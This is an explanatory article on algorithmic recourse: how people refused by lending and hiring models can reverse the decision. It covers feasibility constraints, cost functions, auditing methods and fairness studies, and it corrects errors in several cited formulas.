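# Algorithmic recourse: finding feasible actions that reverse a model's refusal, and what follows when people take them

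## What recourse is and what it is not

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to change a model's decision about them by changing things about themselves that are within their control. The standard example is credit. A lender rejects an application based on a statistical model's output, and the applicant wants to know what she can do to get the loan next time. The same question comes up in hiring, insurance and public benefits. Computer scientists began studying it under the name recourse around 2018, and philosophers have since done so too.

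*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) describes a hypothetical applicant with five credit cards, $3,250 of debt, and no savings or retirement account. A model refuses her, but she could reverse the refusal by cutting her cards to three, paying her debt down to $1,000, or opening both accounts.

### How a model refuses someone

Each of those facts is a feature, a number that goes into the model (1 or 0 for a yes-or-no fact). A linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds of model, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The example gives no weights, so the ones here are invented to fit it. Suppose everybody starts with 100 points. The lender subtracts 9 points per credit card and 8 points per $1,000 of debt, adds 9 for a savings account and 9 for a retirement account, and approves anyone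 with at least 47 points. The applicant loses 45 points for her cards and 26 for her debt, leaving her with 29. She is 18 points short, and each of her three options would add exactly 18.

In the notation of Ustun and colleagues, x is a list of a person's features, w is a list of the model's weights, and the decision is f(x) = sign(⟨w, x⟩). Here ⟨w, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the features, with a constant term that absorbs the threshold, so a total of zero or more means approval (+1). An action a is a list of changes added to x. For example, closing two cards is an action with −2 in the place for cards and 0 everywhere else. The person has recourse if at least one action available to them gives f(x + a) = +1.

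The model's output, ŷ, is a prediction of the true outcome, y, which is +1 if the borrower repays and −1 if she defaults. The two can differ in either direction. The refused applicant might have repaid the loan. If she opens the two accounts, her score rises by 18 points whether or not she has become more likely to repay. Researchers usually define recourse in terms of ŷ alone, and *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) criticises existing methods for this.

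### Competing definitions

For Ustun and colleagues, recourse is a person's ability to get the result she wants from a "fixed model" by changing actionable inputs such as income, as opposed to age or marital status. The model is fixed in the sense that it stays the same while the person changes. Because recourse is an ability, a person can lack it, and an auditor can ask how many of a model's refused applicants do.

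Not everyone uses the term this way. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) collected several competing definitions in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*. One defines recourse as the set of changes itself. Another, from Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (2020), defines it as a systematic process of reversing unfavourable decisions made by bureaucracies as well as algorithms, across a range of possible circumstances. Karimi and colleagues then propose that a person has recourse if she can understand the decision and act on that understanding.

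These definitions give different answers if the lender never tells the applicant about her three options. She still has recourse under the 2019 definition, because the options exist, but not under the survey's, which requires understanding she lacks. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano further require that she can count on reversing bad decisions in general and knows that she can. Most technical work uses something close to the 2019 definition. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) still assumes a fixed, deployed system, and describes the goal as recommendations that take minimal effort, that the person can carry out, and that are valid, meaning that they lead to approval if she follows them.

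### Why the model refused, and what to do about it

The survey opens with a 28-year-old software engineer whose bank has refused her a mortgage. She wants to know why the bank turned her down and what she can do to get the loan in future. An explanation answers the first question, and recourse addresses the second.

Ustun and colleagues point out that actions which reverse a decision need not reflect the principal reasons for it, which US law requires lenders to give. On the invented scorecard above, the biggest deduction is for credit cards, 45 points out of 71, so the cards are a large part of why she failed, but the easiest remedy may well be to open two accounts.

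Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, illustrates the difference between an explanation and a recommendation with a student who gets five out of ten on a multiple-choice calculus exam and fails. An explanation might be that answering A on question 3 and B on question 6 would have raised the mark to seven, a pass. This is true but of little use for next week's resit. A recommendation would be to study derivatives and integrals. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, similarly argue that recourse is a problem of recommending, not explaining. Specialists still use "counterfactuals" and "algorithmic recourse" interchangeably, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of how predictions alter what they predict.

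Full transparency doesn't provide recourse either. Suppose the scorecard also subtracted 80 points from anyone who had ever defaulted on a loan. A person with a past default who closed every card, cleared every debt and opened both accounts would get 38 points, which is below 47. Anyone could read the scorecard and check the sums, but she would still have no way to get the loan.

### Counterfactual explanations and their two faults

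The counterfactuals in question go back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise. In the paper's example, a person who earned £30,000 was refused a loan and would have got it with an income of £45,000. Wachter and her colleagues wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change for a better result. Part of the appeal is that the lender doesn't have to reveal how the model works.

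To find a counterfactual for a person x, they hold the model's weights still and search for an invented person x′ who minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises any gap between the model's output for x′ and the target output y′. The second penalises the distance between x′ and the real person. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. To measure distance, they recommend adding up the changes in all the features, each divided by that feature's typical spread in the data. This tends to leave most features unchanged, so the resulting sentence is short. Since the search can get stuck in a poor solution, they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

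One test of counterfactual explanations used a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For one black student with an exam score of 28, the explanation was that the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 and been white.

This is absurd as advice, and it illustrates the first fault that Ustun and colleagues found in the method, which is that it does not restrict the changes to ones a person can make. Wachter and colleagues did say that a counterfactual's usefulness depends on whether a variable can change, but the formula has no term for this.

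The second fault is that a failed search doesn't show that an applicant has no recourse, since the method may have missed a feasible change. The 2019 paper raises this objection but wrongly describes the method as considering only changes that lead to people already in the training data, when the x′ in the formula is a synthetic point. The objection still holds, because a search that can get stuck doesn't cover every possibility, even when it is restarted a finite number of times. A lender who wants to know whether a model permanently shuts some people out needs a proof that no action works, and this kind of search can't provide one.

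### Whether the refusal was right

The sentence about the black law student is useless as advice, but it could be valuable as evidence. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates recourse from contestation on this basis. Recourse is meant to change a future decision, while contestation is meant to overturn a past one and requires information good enough to trigger a review.

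Recourse and contestation also start from opposite attitudes. Someone who asks for recourse takes the decision as given and cooperates with it, while someone who contests it suspects a mistake or an injustice, which the institution may have an interest in hiding. Grounds for complaint usually involve features like race, sex and age, which the person can't readily change, whereas recourse needs features she can. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. The extra year is the smaller change and makes better advice. They argue that he should be free to use the fact about race to challenge the decision, and that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both purposes.

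Telling a person how to get approved next time implies that she is the one who has to change. If the refusal was discriminatory, that implication is wrong, even if the instructions are accurate.

Errors in the file are simpler to resolve. Suppose the applicant's real debt is $1,000 and the lender's record of $3,250 is out of date. She already meets the condition for approval, so the lender only has to correct its record. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call this appeal and distinguish it from recourse in the narrow sense, where the data are correct and the person has to act. Since the lender often can't tell which case applies, they suggest a notice that covers both. It would list the profile needed for approval, tell the person whom to contact if she already fits it, and otherwise give her a deadline for making the changes.

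### The argument from agency

Why should anyone be owed recourse? Ustun and colleagues answer briefly that people should have some agency over decisions about loans, jobs and social services, and that recourse is a precise form of it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the argument in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. People reach distant goals through chains of smaller steps. Someone who wants a holiday in Hawaii next year might take a course to get a certificate, to get a second job, to save up for the ticket.
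2. Planning like this makes sense only if she can trust that the steps will work, or that she can put things right when one of them fails.
3. Algorithms and bureaucracies control many of the steps. A refused car loan can cost a person the job she needed the car for, and whatever she needed the wages for.
4. After a refusal she can make a new plan only if something she could do would reverse it, and she knows what that is.
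5. Long-term planning, and the trust it depends on, are essential parts of a good life.

So people need recourse they can rely on. The paper compares it with friendship, following the philosopher Philip Pettit. A friend would still be on your side if circumstances were different, and doing you a single favour doesn't make someone a friend. The paper also offers a Kantian version of the argument, based on human dignity, understood as the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life.

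The weakest premise seems to be that a person needs to reverse the refusal. A borrower can often carry out her plan by going to another lender, without recourse from the first. The argument is stronger when only one institution can grant what the person needs, as with a passport or a public benefit.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano raise a different objection. Recourse puts the work on individuals, and the people who need it most often have the least time and money to spare, so it might be better to make their lives less precarious in the first place. They reply that society can do both, and that the wealthy already have recourse because they can pay lawyers to get rid of parking tickets and call in favours to get jobs. That is a good reason to distribute recourse more fairly, but it is a weaker answer to the concern about burdening people who, for example, already work two jobs.

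Ji (2026) points to another limit in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. Recourse usually begins after somebody has set the target, such as credit or admission, so it leaves out how that target became worth wanting. For example, an applicant can learn how to qualify for a loan without learning whether she should take one.

The argument doesn't imply that every model should respond to what people do. In *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023), Kothari, Kulynych, Ustun and colleagues concede that content moderation models should assign predictions that a person's actions can't change. Otherwise malicious users could alter their posts until they got past the filter. In lending and hiring, they say, predictions should show some sensitivity to people's actions. The same test for actions that flip a prediction can therefore reveal a way forward for a refused borrower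 or a security hole that a spammer could exploit. Criminal justice falls in between. Ustun and colleagues don't assume a universal right to recourse there, but they think a defendant should be able to reverse a prediction of reoffending by clearing their criminal record, since otherwise the model would condemn some people on their age alone.

Recourse is desirable in lending, so suppose the lender tells the applicant with five cards to close two of them. The advice is useful only if she can act on it, which depends on her circumstances and on what the lender has assumed about them. The lender might not honour the advice when she reapplies, perhaps a year later and perhaps under a different model. Even if she gets the loan, it may not help her, because a borrower who wins approval without becoming better able to repay may default.

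## Which changes count as feasible

Proving that an applicant has or lacks recourse requires first specifying every change open to her. These changes form her action set, A(x), which depends on her current features, x. For example, she can close only as many credit cards as she has.

Ustun and colleagues build the set one feature at a time. For each feature j they specify a set Aⱼ(x) of permitted changes, each of which must lead to a value that the feature can take. They call a feature immutable if the only permitted change is zero, and conditionally immutable if this holds for some people only. A doctorate is conditionally immutable, because people who have one can't lose it but other people can earn one. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, add rules that tie features together:

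A(x) = {a : aⱼ ∈ Aⱼ(x) for every j, G(x, a) ≤ 0 and H(x, a) = 0}.

G stands for the rules that limit some combination of changes, and H for the rules that require an exact equality. Doing nothing is always feasible.

### Six kinds of constraint

The table gives a lending example of each common kind, mostly adapted from Kothari and colleagues. A prime marks a feature's value after the action, so cards′ is the current number of cards plus the change.

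| Kind | Lending example | Formula | Binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immutability | The number of dependants stays the same | dependants′ = dependants | one feature |
| One-way change | Someone who has applied before can't become a first-time applicant | reapplicant′ ≥ reapplicant | one feature |
| Whole numbers | Nobody has half a credit card, or more than ten | cards′ ∈ {0, 1, …, 10} | one feature |
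| Categorical encoding | An applicant is either married or single | married′ + single′ = 1 | several |
| If-then rule | A person without a job works no hours | hours′ ≤ 168 × employed′ | several |
| Deterministic link | A longer account history makes the person older | age′ − age = history′ − history | several |

In the if-then rule, 168 is the number of hours in a week. If the applicant has no job, the right-hand side is zero and so are her hours. (Kothari and colleagues print the formula with the two features swapped, which would let an unemployed person work any number of hours.)

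The last rule explains how age can change even though nobody can change it at will. A borrower who needs two more years of account history will be two years older when she has them. If she is 58 and the model treats people differently from age 60, she will be in the older group by then.

The ceiling of ten cards matters because limits on features affect who is found to have recourse. Ustun and colleagues prove that without limits, a linear model that uses even one changeable feature gives everybody recourse, because a large enough change in that feature, such as income, outweighs everything else. If the limits are too tight, the auditor will wrongly report that some people have no recourse. Ustun and colleagues advise setting loose limits and relying on the cost of an action to expose absurd demands, such as raising one's income from $50,000 to $1 million.

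### Why joint constraints are hard to search

When each rule restricts only one feature, it is easy to check whether an applicant can reverse a linear model's refusal. They can if their total points reach the threshold when every feature is set to its most favourable permitted value. The applicant with a past default failed this check because they had only 38 points after every permitted improvement.

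Checking each feature separately fails when features are jointly constrained, because their best values may be incompatible. In a model that Ustun and colleagues trained on German credit data, owning a home and renting one both have positive weights relative to living rent-free. The researchers treat both features as unchangeable. Otherwise, the check would have counted the points for owning and renting at once.

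More general search methods have their own troubles:

- Some methods nudge the features in small steps towards a better score. The steps pass through values like "half married", and rounding them off at the end can break a rule.
- Other methods look for approved people in the existing data. They miss any feasible combination of features that nobody in the data happens to have.
- A third approach generates a large number of changes and throws out the infeasible ones. It can prove that no action works only if it generates every possible change, and the waste grows with each joint rule.

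Kothari and colleagues encode *Give Me Some Credit*, a public dataset of borrowers, using five yes-or-no features for the share of the credit limit that a person uses (at least 10%, at least 20% and so on), three for income and four for loans. These twelve features have 4,096 combinations, but only 216 make sense, since nobody can use at least half of their limit without using at least a fifth. A method that picked combinations at random would have to discard about 95% of them.

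Cheon and colleagues reduce the problem by splitting the features into groups that no rule connects and checking each group separately. In their version of the German data, 29 of the 36 features have no rule linking them to another feature, and the other seven form three groups. Methods that ignore the rules that link features will recommend impossible changes, often with no sign of an error.

### "Cannot change" and "should not be asked to change"

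A feature may be treated as immutable because changing it is impossible or merely because it would be improper to ask for the change. The formula represents these very different reasons the same way.

**Age** is the clear case of "cannot". All a person can do about it is wait.

A single applicant could in principle marry to get a loan, but Ustun and colleagues treat marital status as fixed because it "should not be considered actionable", which is a moral judgement. The same reasoning applies to the number of dependants, since people can have children but a lender should not advise on it.

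An audit that treats marital status as unchangeable will count a single woman as having no recourse even if the model would approve her once she married. That seems like the right verdict on the model, but it means that nothing a lender could decently ask of her would work, which is a weaker claim than that nothing she could do would work. Auditors should say which of the two they have found.

Nobody can give back a degree, so a recourse method should not recommend lowering someone's education. Whether to count earning a degree as feasible is less clear, because it is possible for many people but takes years. Ustun and colleagues let education rise in one of their credit datasets, while *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* doesn't let it change for anyone in its simulated loan data.

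 The open question is how much effort a lender may reasonably expect, and that is a matter of cost.

A guarantor is someone who promises to repay a loan if the borrower doesn't. Ustun, Kothari and Cheon and their colleagues all treat gaining a guarantor as feasible for any applicant. Whether an applicant can actually find one depends on her relatives and their finances, so no single rule is right for everyone.

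Past late payments are the most awkward case because nobody can undo a missed payment, but a count of recent ones falls as time passes. Ustun and colleagues lock the history of overdue payments in one dataset and treat missed payments as changeable in two others, which can produce strange results. For one 28-year-old, they print a flipset, a list of alternative actions that would each win approval. It includes cutting her payments that were 30 to 59 days late from one to zero, which only waiting could achieve. It also includes raising her payments that were 60 to 89 days late from zero to one, which she could easily do but nobody should advise.

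Kothari and colleagues handle time better in their data on home-equity loans. They treat the record of whether a borrower was ever 90 days late as fixed, but let the time since her last missed payment increase. They tie that time to the length of her account history, so moving it past the three-year mark also adds three years to the history.

The lender can also change the feature. Ustun and colleagues traced a lack of recourse in one model to an indicator of whether a person had ever defaulted, and suggested replacing it with an indicator of whether she had defaulted recently. A borrower with a past default could then change the indicator by going long enough without another.

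### Constraints that belong to one person

Kothari and colleagues use the term "inherent constraints" for rules that apply to everyone, such as physical limits and the logic of how the data is encoded. An auditor can identify most of them from a description of the data. Other constraints are personal, such as having no relative who could act as guarantor.

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* divides personal constraints into hard and soft. A hard constraint rules out changing a feature for that person. Soft constraints record how difficult she finds the remaining changes and how far she can take them. For example, she might find it easy to raise her income, but only by 10%, and very hard to raise her savings, but by as much as 50%. Before recommending anything, the proposed system asks people to sort the features into ones they can and can't change. They may also rank the changeable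 ones or score their difficulty. The system then excludes the features they can't change and penalizes changes to the difficult ones more heavily.

The researchers drew the answers to these questions at random instead of asking real people, mostly for simulated loan applicants who could change at most four features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They compared an exact solver, which used the equations behind the simulation, with a faster neural network. They measured both validity and plausibility, counting a recommendation as plausible if the resulting profile was at least as likely, given the data, as the person's old one.

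| Features each person can change | Valid, exact solver | Mean cost, exact solver | Valid, neural network | Plausible, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 0.057 | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 0.070 | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 0.078 | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 0.077 | 83.6% | 25.8% |

The exact solver can return only plausible profiles, so it fails for more people as their options shrink. The network favors plausible profiles but can also return unusual ones, which is how it continues to get people approved. The plausibility rule causes part of the solver's decline. Without the rule, the solver found valid actions for more people, but its success rate still fell as their options shrank.

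The cost column looks reassuring, but it covers valid recommendations only. The people with the hardest cases probably drop out of the average.

Soft constraints did less harm. When simulated applicants ranked the four features by difficulty without ruling any out, the exact solver's validity stayed at 95.9% because the same actions were still available. But the solver still recommended that 39% to 49% of applicants change the feature they had ranked hardest, down from 61% when it ignored the rankings. If "hardest" really meant "impossible" for some of them, they could not have followed that advice.

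The fairness experiment used the same simulated loans. Each person could change only two features, mostly income and savings for a "privileged" group and mostly loan amount and duration for everyone else. The researchers assigned race at random, so that it had no effect on any other feature, and gave the privileged profile to 90% of white applicants and 5% of non-white ones. The recommendations then differed by race in effort and plausibility. Non-white women fared worst, because women already faced recommendations that took more effort than men's. The researchers built in the racial difference, so the result isn't evidence that real lenders' applicants differ in this way. It does show that an auditor who assumes everyone can change the same features would miss such a gap if it existed.

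The study describes a person's options as a list of features with a range for each. This format cannot express personal constraints that link features, such as being able to work longer hours or take a course, but not both.

### Auditing with indisputable constraints only

Kothari and colleagues argue that auditors can learn something useful without asking people about their circumstances. Everyone faces the inherent constraints plus some of their own, so the actions a person can actually take are a subset of those the auditor considers. If none of the auditor's actions wins approval, the person has no recourse. If one does, she may still be unable to take it. Such an audit can therefore show that a model leaves some people without recourse, but not that it gives everyone recourse. In the simulation above, an auditor who assumed that all four features were changeable would report recourse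 for 96% of people, even if each person could change only one and the true figure was 22%.

The argument fails if the auditor locks something that a person could change. Cheon and colleagues describe their action set for the German data as conservative and limited to indisputable constraints, yet it locks the loan amount and duration, as does the version by Kothari and colleagues. An applicant can surely ask for a smaller loan. Ustun and colleagues recommend this to one woman in the same data, cutting her request from $7,432 to $3,684. A loan half the size may not meet her needs, but the constraint is then open to dispute, and a finding that she has no recourse depends on whether the loan amount should count as fixed.

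When people disagree about which actions are feasible, Cheon and colleagues suggest that an auditor repeat the audit under every proposed action set. If no action in any of the sets would reverse an applicant's refusal, the disagreement doesn't matter for her. They also lift one constraint at a time to see which ones prevent predictions from changing. In a model that predicts rearrest among released prisoners in New York, lifting the constraint on age at release or on the record of drug abuse did the most to make fixed predictions changeable.

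Kothari and colleagues suggest keeping only the constraints that all parties accept. This is cautious, but it lets any party, including the lender, veto a constraint. Each constraint the lender rejects enlarges the action set, which can only make the model look better. For example, if the lender rejects a constraint that treats marital status as fixed, a single applicant who could get a loan only by marrying is no longer counted as lacking recourse.

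Asking applicants directly about their constraints has problems too. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* assumes that they answer truthfully, since a false answer would only get them worse advice. The paper acknowledges that applicants could gain by exaggerating their constraints if a government helped people who had few options.

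## How the difficulty of an action is measured

An action set can include both closing a credit card and tripling one's income. To choose between them, or to compare how hard it is for different people to reverse a refusal, a recourse method needs a cost function, which assigns each feasible action a number representing its difficulty.

Ustun and colleagues require only that the cost function is never negative, that taking no action has zero cost, and that a larger change to a feature never has a lower cost than a smaller one. Their formula for the last condition, cost(a; x) ≤ cost(a + ε1ⱼ; x), only makes sense for increases. Taken literally, it would give every decrease zero cost, such as closing a card or paying off debt. A wide variety of functions meet these three conditions, and the easiest action can depend on which function is used.

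### Counting in percentiles

Both cost functions in the 2019 paper use percentiles. Qⱼ(v) is the share of the target population whose value for feature j is v or lower, so someone with a Q of 0.60 for income earns at least as much as 60% of that population. Unlike a distance in dollars or years, a distance in percentiles doesn't depend on the units, and it reflects how people are distributed across the feature's values. By default, one percentile counts the same in every feature, but an expert can override this by stating how hard each feature is to change relative to a baseline feature.

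For audits, the paper proposes the maximum percentile shift:

cost(a; x) = maxⱼ |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)|.

One measure of an action's difficulty is the largest percentile shift it makes in any one feature. If an applicant's easiest successful action scores 0.25, then every successful action moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. An auditor can use this measure to test several limits on feature changes in one run. She starts with loose limits, finds each person's lowest score, and counts how many people score above 0.5 or 0.9. Those above 0.5 would have no recourse if nobody could move a feature by more than 50 percentiles.

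The function counts only the largest shift in any one feature, so it rates shifting ten features by 24 percentiles each as easier than shifting one feature by 26. This is tolerable in an audit, where the number is only a minimum, but it would lead to bad advice.

Measuring difficulty by percentile shifts can make yes-or-no features look much harder to change than they are. Suppose, with invented percentiles, that the applicant with five cards has the same three options. Closing two cards would take her from the 85th percentile to the 60th, and paying down her debt would take her from the 55th to the 25th. Her third option is to open a savings account, which 70% of people have, and a retirement account, which 40% have. She has neither, so she would move from the 30th percentile to the 100th for savings accounts and from the 60th to the 100th for retirement accounts. The three options have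 difficulty scores of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.70, so opening the two accounts ranks as by far the hardest, even though she could perhaps do it in an afternoon.

The same thing happens with any yes-or-no feature, because the measured difficulty of going from "no" to "yes" equals the share of people who already have the thing. If 95% of people own a telephone and 2% hold a doctorate, getting a telephone scores 0.95 and earning a doctorate scores 0.02, even though the doctorate is harder to get.

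For flipsets, the paper proposes a second function, the total log-percentile shift, which is meant to capture the idea that climbing gets harder near the top. In its corrected form it is

cost(a; x) = Σⱼ ln[(1 − Qⱼ(xⱼ)) / (1 − Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ))].

Here 1 − Q is the share of people above the applicant. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 55th has a difficulty of ln(0.50/0.45) = 0.105, while moving from the 90th to the 95th has a difficulty of ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693, more than six times as much. Halving the share of people above her always has a difficulty of 0.693, so moving from the 50th percentile to the 75th counts as exactly as difficult as moving from the 90th to the 95th.

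Ustun and colleagues print the fraction upside down in both their 2018 workshop paper and the 2019 version. As printed, the formula gives the two costs above as −0.105 and −0.693, but costs can't be negative. A program that minimised it would raise every feature as far as possible. The flipsets in the paper list much smaller changes, such as raising the most recent card payment from $0 to $790, so the software that produced them almost certainly used a different formula.

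Even with the fraction the right way up, the formula gives downward moves a negative cost. Paying down debt from the 95th percentile to the 90th would have a cost of −0.693, as if it were a reward. For features like debt, one fix is to use the share of people who owe less than the applicant instead of the share who owe more. The formula also gives no finite cost for reaching the top of a feature, because nobody is left above. For a yes-or-no feature, "yes" is the top, so the formula needs some adjustment before it can assign a cost to opening a savings account.

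### A bound on the average cost

The 2019 paper also offers a theorem about how much recourse costs on average. It considers costs of the form cₓ‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the ordinary straight-line length of the action and cₓ is a scaling factor for the person. The theorem concerns the average, over everyone the model refuses, of the cost of their cheapest successful action:

average cost ≤ p⁺γ⁺ + p⁻γ⁻ + 2γᵐᵃˣR.

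p⁺ is the share of refused people who would have repaid, and p⁻ is the share who would have defaulted. Each γ is a cost calculated from the points a person gets from changeable features alone. γ⁺ is the average cost for the repayers, γ⁻ is the average for the defaulters, and γᵐᵃˣ is the largest for anyone. R is the share of refused people for whom those points have the wrong sign, which means zero or below for a repayer and zero or above for a defaulter.

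The theorem implies that a lender can limit the average difficulty of recourse by avoiding models that require enormous changes from anyone, and by using changeable features that distinguish well between repayers and defaulters among the people it refuses.

This is an appealing idea, but the proof depends on a lemma that is wrong as printed. The correct minimum cost is easy to work out directly, assuming that the changeable features can take any value:

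1. A refused applicant's score, ⟨w, x⟩, is negative, so she needs |⟨w, x⟩| more points.
2. Write w_A for the weights of the changeable features. An action a adds ⟨w_A, a⟩ points, which can never be more than ‖w_A‖ × ‖a‖ (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality).
3. So the action must have a length of at least |⟨w, x⟩| / ‖w_A‖. She can achieve exactly this by changing each feature in proportion to its weight.

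The printed lemma instead gives |⟨w_A, x_A⟩| / ‖w_A‖², where x_A stands for the changeable features. It squares the denominator and leaves the fixed features out of the numerator. In a model with one feature, a weight of 2 and no constant, a person with x = −1 scores −2 and needs to raise x by 1 to reach zero. The lemma's formula gives 0.5, which would raise her score only to −1, so the model would refuse her again.

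The other mistake can be much worse. Suppose the changeable feature has a weight of 1 and a value of 0, and the fixed features contribute −10 points. She needs to change the feature by 10, but the lemma gives 0.

The same problem affects the theorem. If everyone the first model refuses has x = −1 and would default, and cₓ is 1, the bound is 0.5 but the true average cost is 1. Informative changeable features may still tend to lower the cost of recourse, but this theorem doesn't establish that. The paper's audits are unaffected because they calculate each person's lowest cost with a solver instead of using the bound.

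### Costs that differ between groups

One of those audits looks at young borrowers. Young adults in the United States often lack the credit history to get loans, so lenders' training data contain too few of them. To imitate this, Ustun and colleagues trained two models on the *Give Me Some Credit* dataset. They trained the baseline model on data from 112,500 people, and the "biased" model on the same data without the 14,380 people under 35. They set each model's threshold so that it approved 10% of people, and treated every feature as changeable except age and number of dependants.

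The median cost for young adults was 0.14 under the baseline model and 0.66 under the model trained without anyone their age. Under the second model, half of them would have had to move some feature by 66 percentiles or more. The gap between the models was smaller for other age groups. Both models had the same approval rate, action sets and cost function, so the difference comes from leaving young adults out of the training data. An auditor who checked only the overall approval rate would not have detected it.

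The second audit used the German credit data, which cover 1,000 people, and a model trained without sex as a feature. Ustun and colleagues compared men and women with the same true outcome and similar predicted risk, and found that the difficulty of recourse could still differ by sex. They show the difference in a chart but don't quantify it.

In the flipsets for a matched man and woman, both could win approval by getting a telephone and taking a smaller, shorter loan. She would have to cut her request by 88%, from $7,432 to $912, and he would have to cut his by 77%, from $15,857 to $3,684. One pair proves nothing about men and women in general, but it illustrates how a model that ignores sex can still treat men and women differently. Two people can have the same score for different reasons, and if one of them lost most of her points on features she can't change, she has to make up the shortfall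 with the ones she can.

### Making the costs equal

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse Across Groups*, tried to remove such gaps during training. They defined a refused person's recourse as the distance to the nearest point the model would approve, averaged this over the refused members of each group, and penalised the model for the difference between the two averages. Since changing the model also changes who gets refused, they trained the model in rounds, and each round used the refusals from the one before.

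Gupta and colleagues argue that a lender can't equalise recourse by handing out equally difficult flipsets instead of changing the model, because people in the advantaged group would still have easier options and could take them. They also reject the complaint that equalising recourse lowers the standard for disadvantaged people, because they think it assumes that the original standard was right.

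The table gives the reduction in the gap for linear support vector machines, a type of classifier, and for more flexible polynomial ones. The ProPublica data concern reoffending, and the "credit" data concern missed card payments.

| Dataset | Groups | Linear, training data | Linear, new people | Polynomial, training data | Polynomial, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | women, men | 80% | 0% | 91% | 23% |
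| Credit | married, not married | 52% | 29% | 51% | 50% |
| ProPublica | women, men | 84% | 16% | 99% | 23% |
| Give Me Some Credit | under 35, older | 90% | 9% | 100% | 55% |

The fix lowered accuracy by at most 1%. But most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers tested the models on people outside the training data, where improvement matters. Part of this drop may be noise, since three of the four test sets contained only 200 people.

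Gupta and colleagues also have a method for models whose inner workings they can't see. They fit a simple linear model to the complicated one to estimate how far each refused person is from approval. They then retrain the complicated model, giving less weight to refused people who are far from approval, so that the boundary moves towards them. This closed between 14% and 100% of the gap for new people, but with a greater loss of accuracy, up to about 7% in some cases.

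A more basic problem with equalising groups' average distance to approval is that the distances ignore which actions are possible and treat every feature as equally hard to change. The nearest approved point for a 30-year-old might be a 40-year-old. The averages also cover only refused people. A model could close the gap without helping anyone, either by refusing additional women who then fall just short of the threshold, which lowers the women's average, or by making approval harder for men to reach.

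Later work has moved away from trying to make recourse equally difficult for every group. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of that approach and links fairness in recourse to fairness in the original decisions. Its algorithm, MISOB, targets what the paper calls social burden. In tests on real datasets, MISOB reduced that burden for every group without hurting overall accuracy, which is a better result than a smaller gap between groups.

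### Is a percentile of income as hard as a percentile of savings?

All of these comparisons assume that the cost function measures difficulty. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) dispute this in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. A thousand dollars of income, a year in the same job and one fewer credit card have no natural common scale, and they argue that one can't be derived from the distribution of the training data.

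Percentiles measure an applicant's position relative to other people, so a shift in percentile can misrepresent how hard a change is to make. If most applicants earn between $40,000 and $45,000, a $2,000 raise could move someone past a third of them. Where incomes are more spread out, the same raise might move her past only 3%. The raise is no harder to get in the first population, but measured in percentiles it counts as about ten times as difficult. Equal percentile shifts in different features also count as equally difficult, even though moving up five percentiles in account history might require only waiting, while moving up five in income might require a promotion.

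The defaults could still be useful if they roughly matched what people find difficult. The way to find out is to ask them.

### What people say they would do

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, ran the largest of these studies, with 362 Japanese workers interested in a car loan. Each participant imagined applying for one and submitted a real profile of 16 items, including education, job rank, working hours and English test score. Two weeks later, everyone received a refusal and five plans for reversing it. The researchers built the plans from the profiles of people with higher incomes, choosing two profiles close to the participant's own and three at random.

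Participants rated each plan from 1 to 7 on whether it was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and on whether they would carry it out. The researchers compared the 1,738 usable ratings with two common measures of distance. One counts the features that change, and the other adds up the changes, each as a fraction of the feature's range.

Neither distance was detectably related to whether people found a plan reasonable as an explanation. Some participants distrusted the smallest plans. One, told to go from junior college to university, wrote "That's it?" and gave the plan a 2. Another participant received a plan with ten changes, including a rise from ordinary employee to company president, and gave it a 7 because "The career is too different".

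People were most willing to carry out the smallest plans, as measured by distance, and their willingness fell as the plans grew, then levelled off. Minimising distance therefore seems a reasonable way to find plans that people would try, as long as a small plan exists. When every available plan is large, slight differences in distance do little to predict which one a person would choose.

The design makes the results about explanations hard to interpret. In the scenario, the lender refused everyone because the loan was too large for their income, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the profiles. A participant who doubted that two more hours of telework would get her a car loan was therefore right. *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection* (Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima, 2025) later proposed an objective that accounts for how relevant each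 feature is to the decision. The 2024 study also didn't test percentile shifts, so it is only indirect evidence about the cost functions of Ustun and colleagues.

### Weights chosen by experts and weights learned from choices

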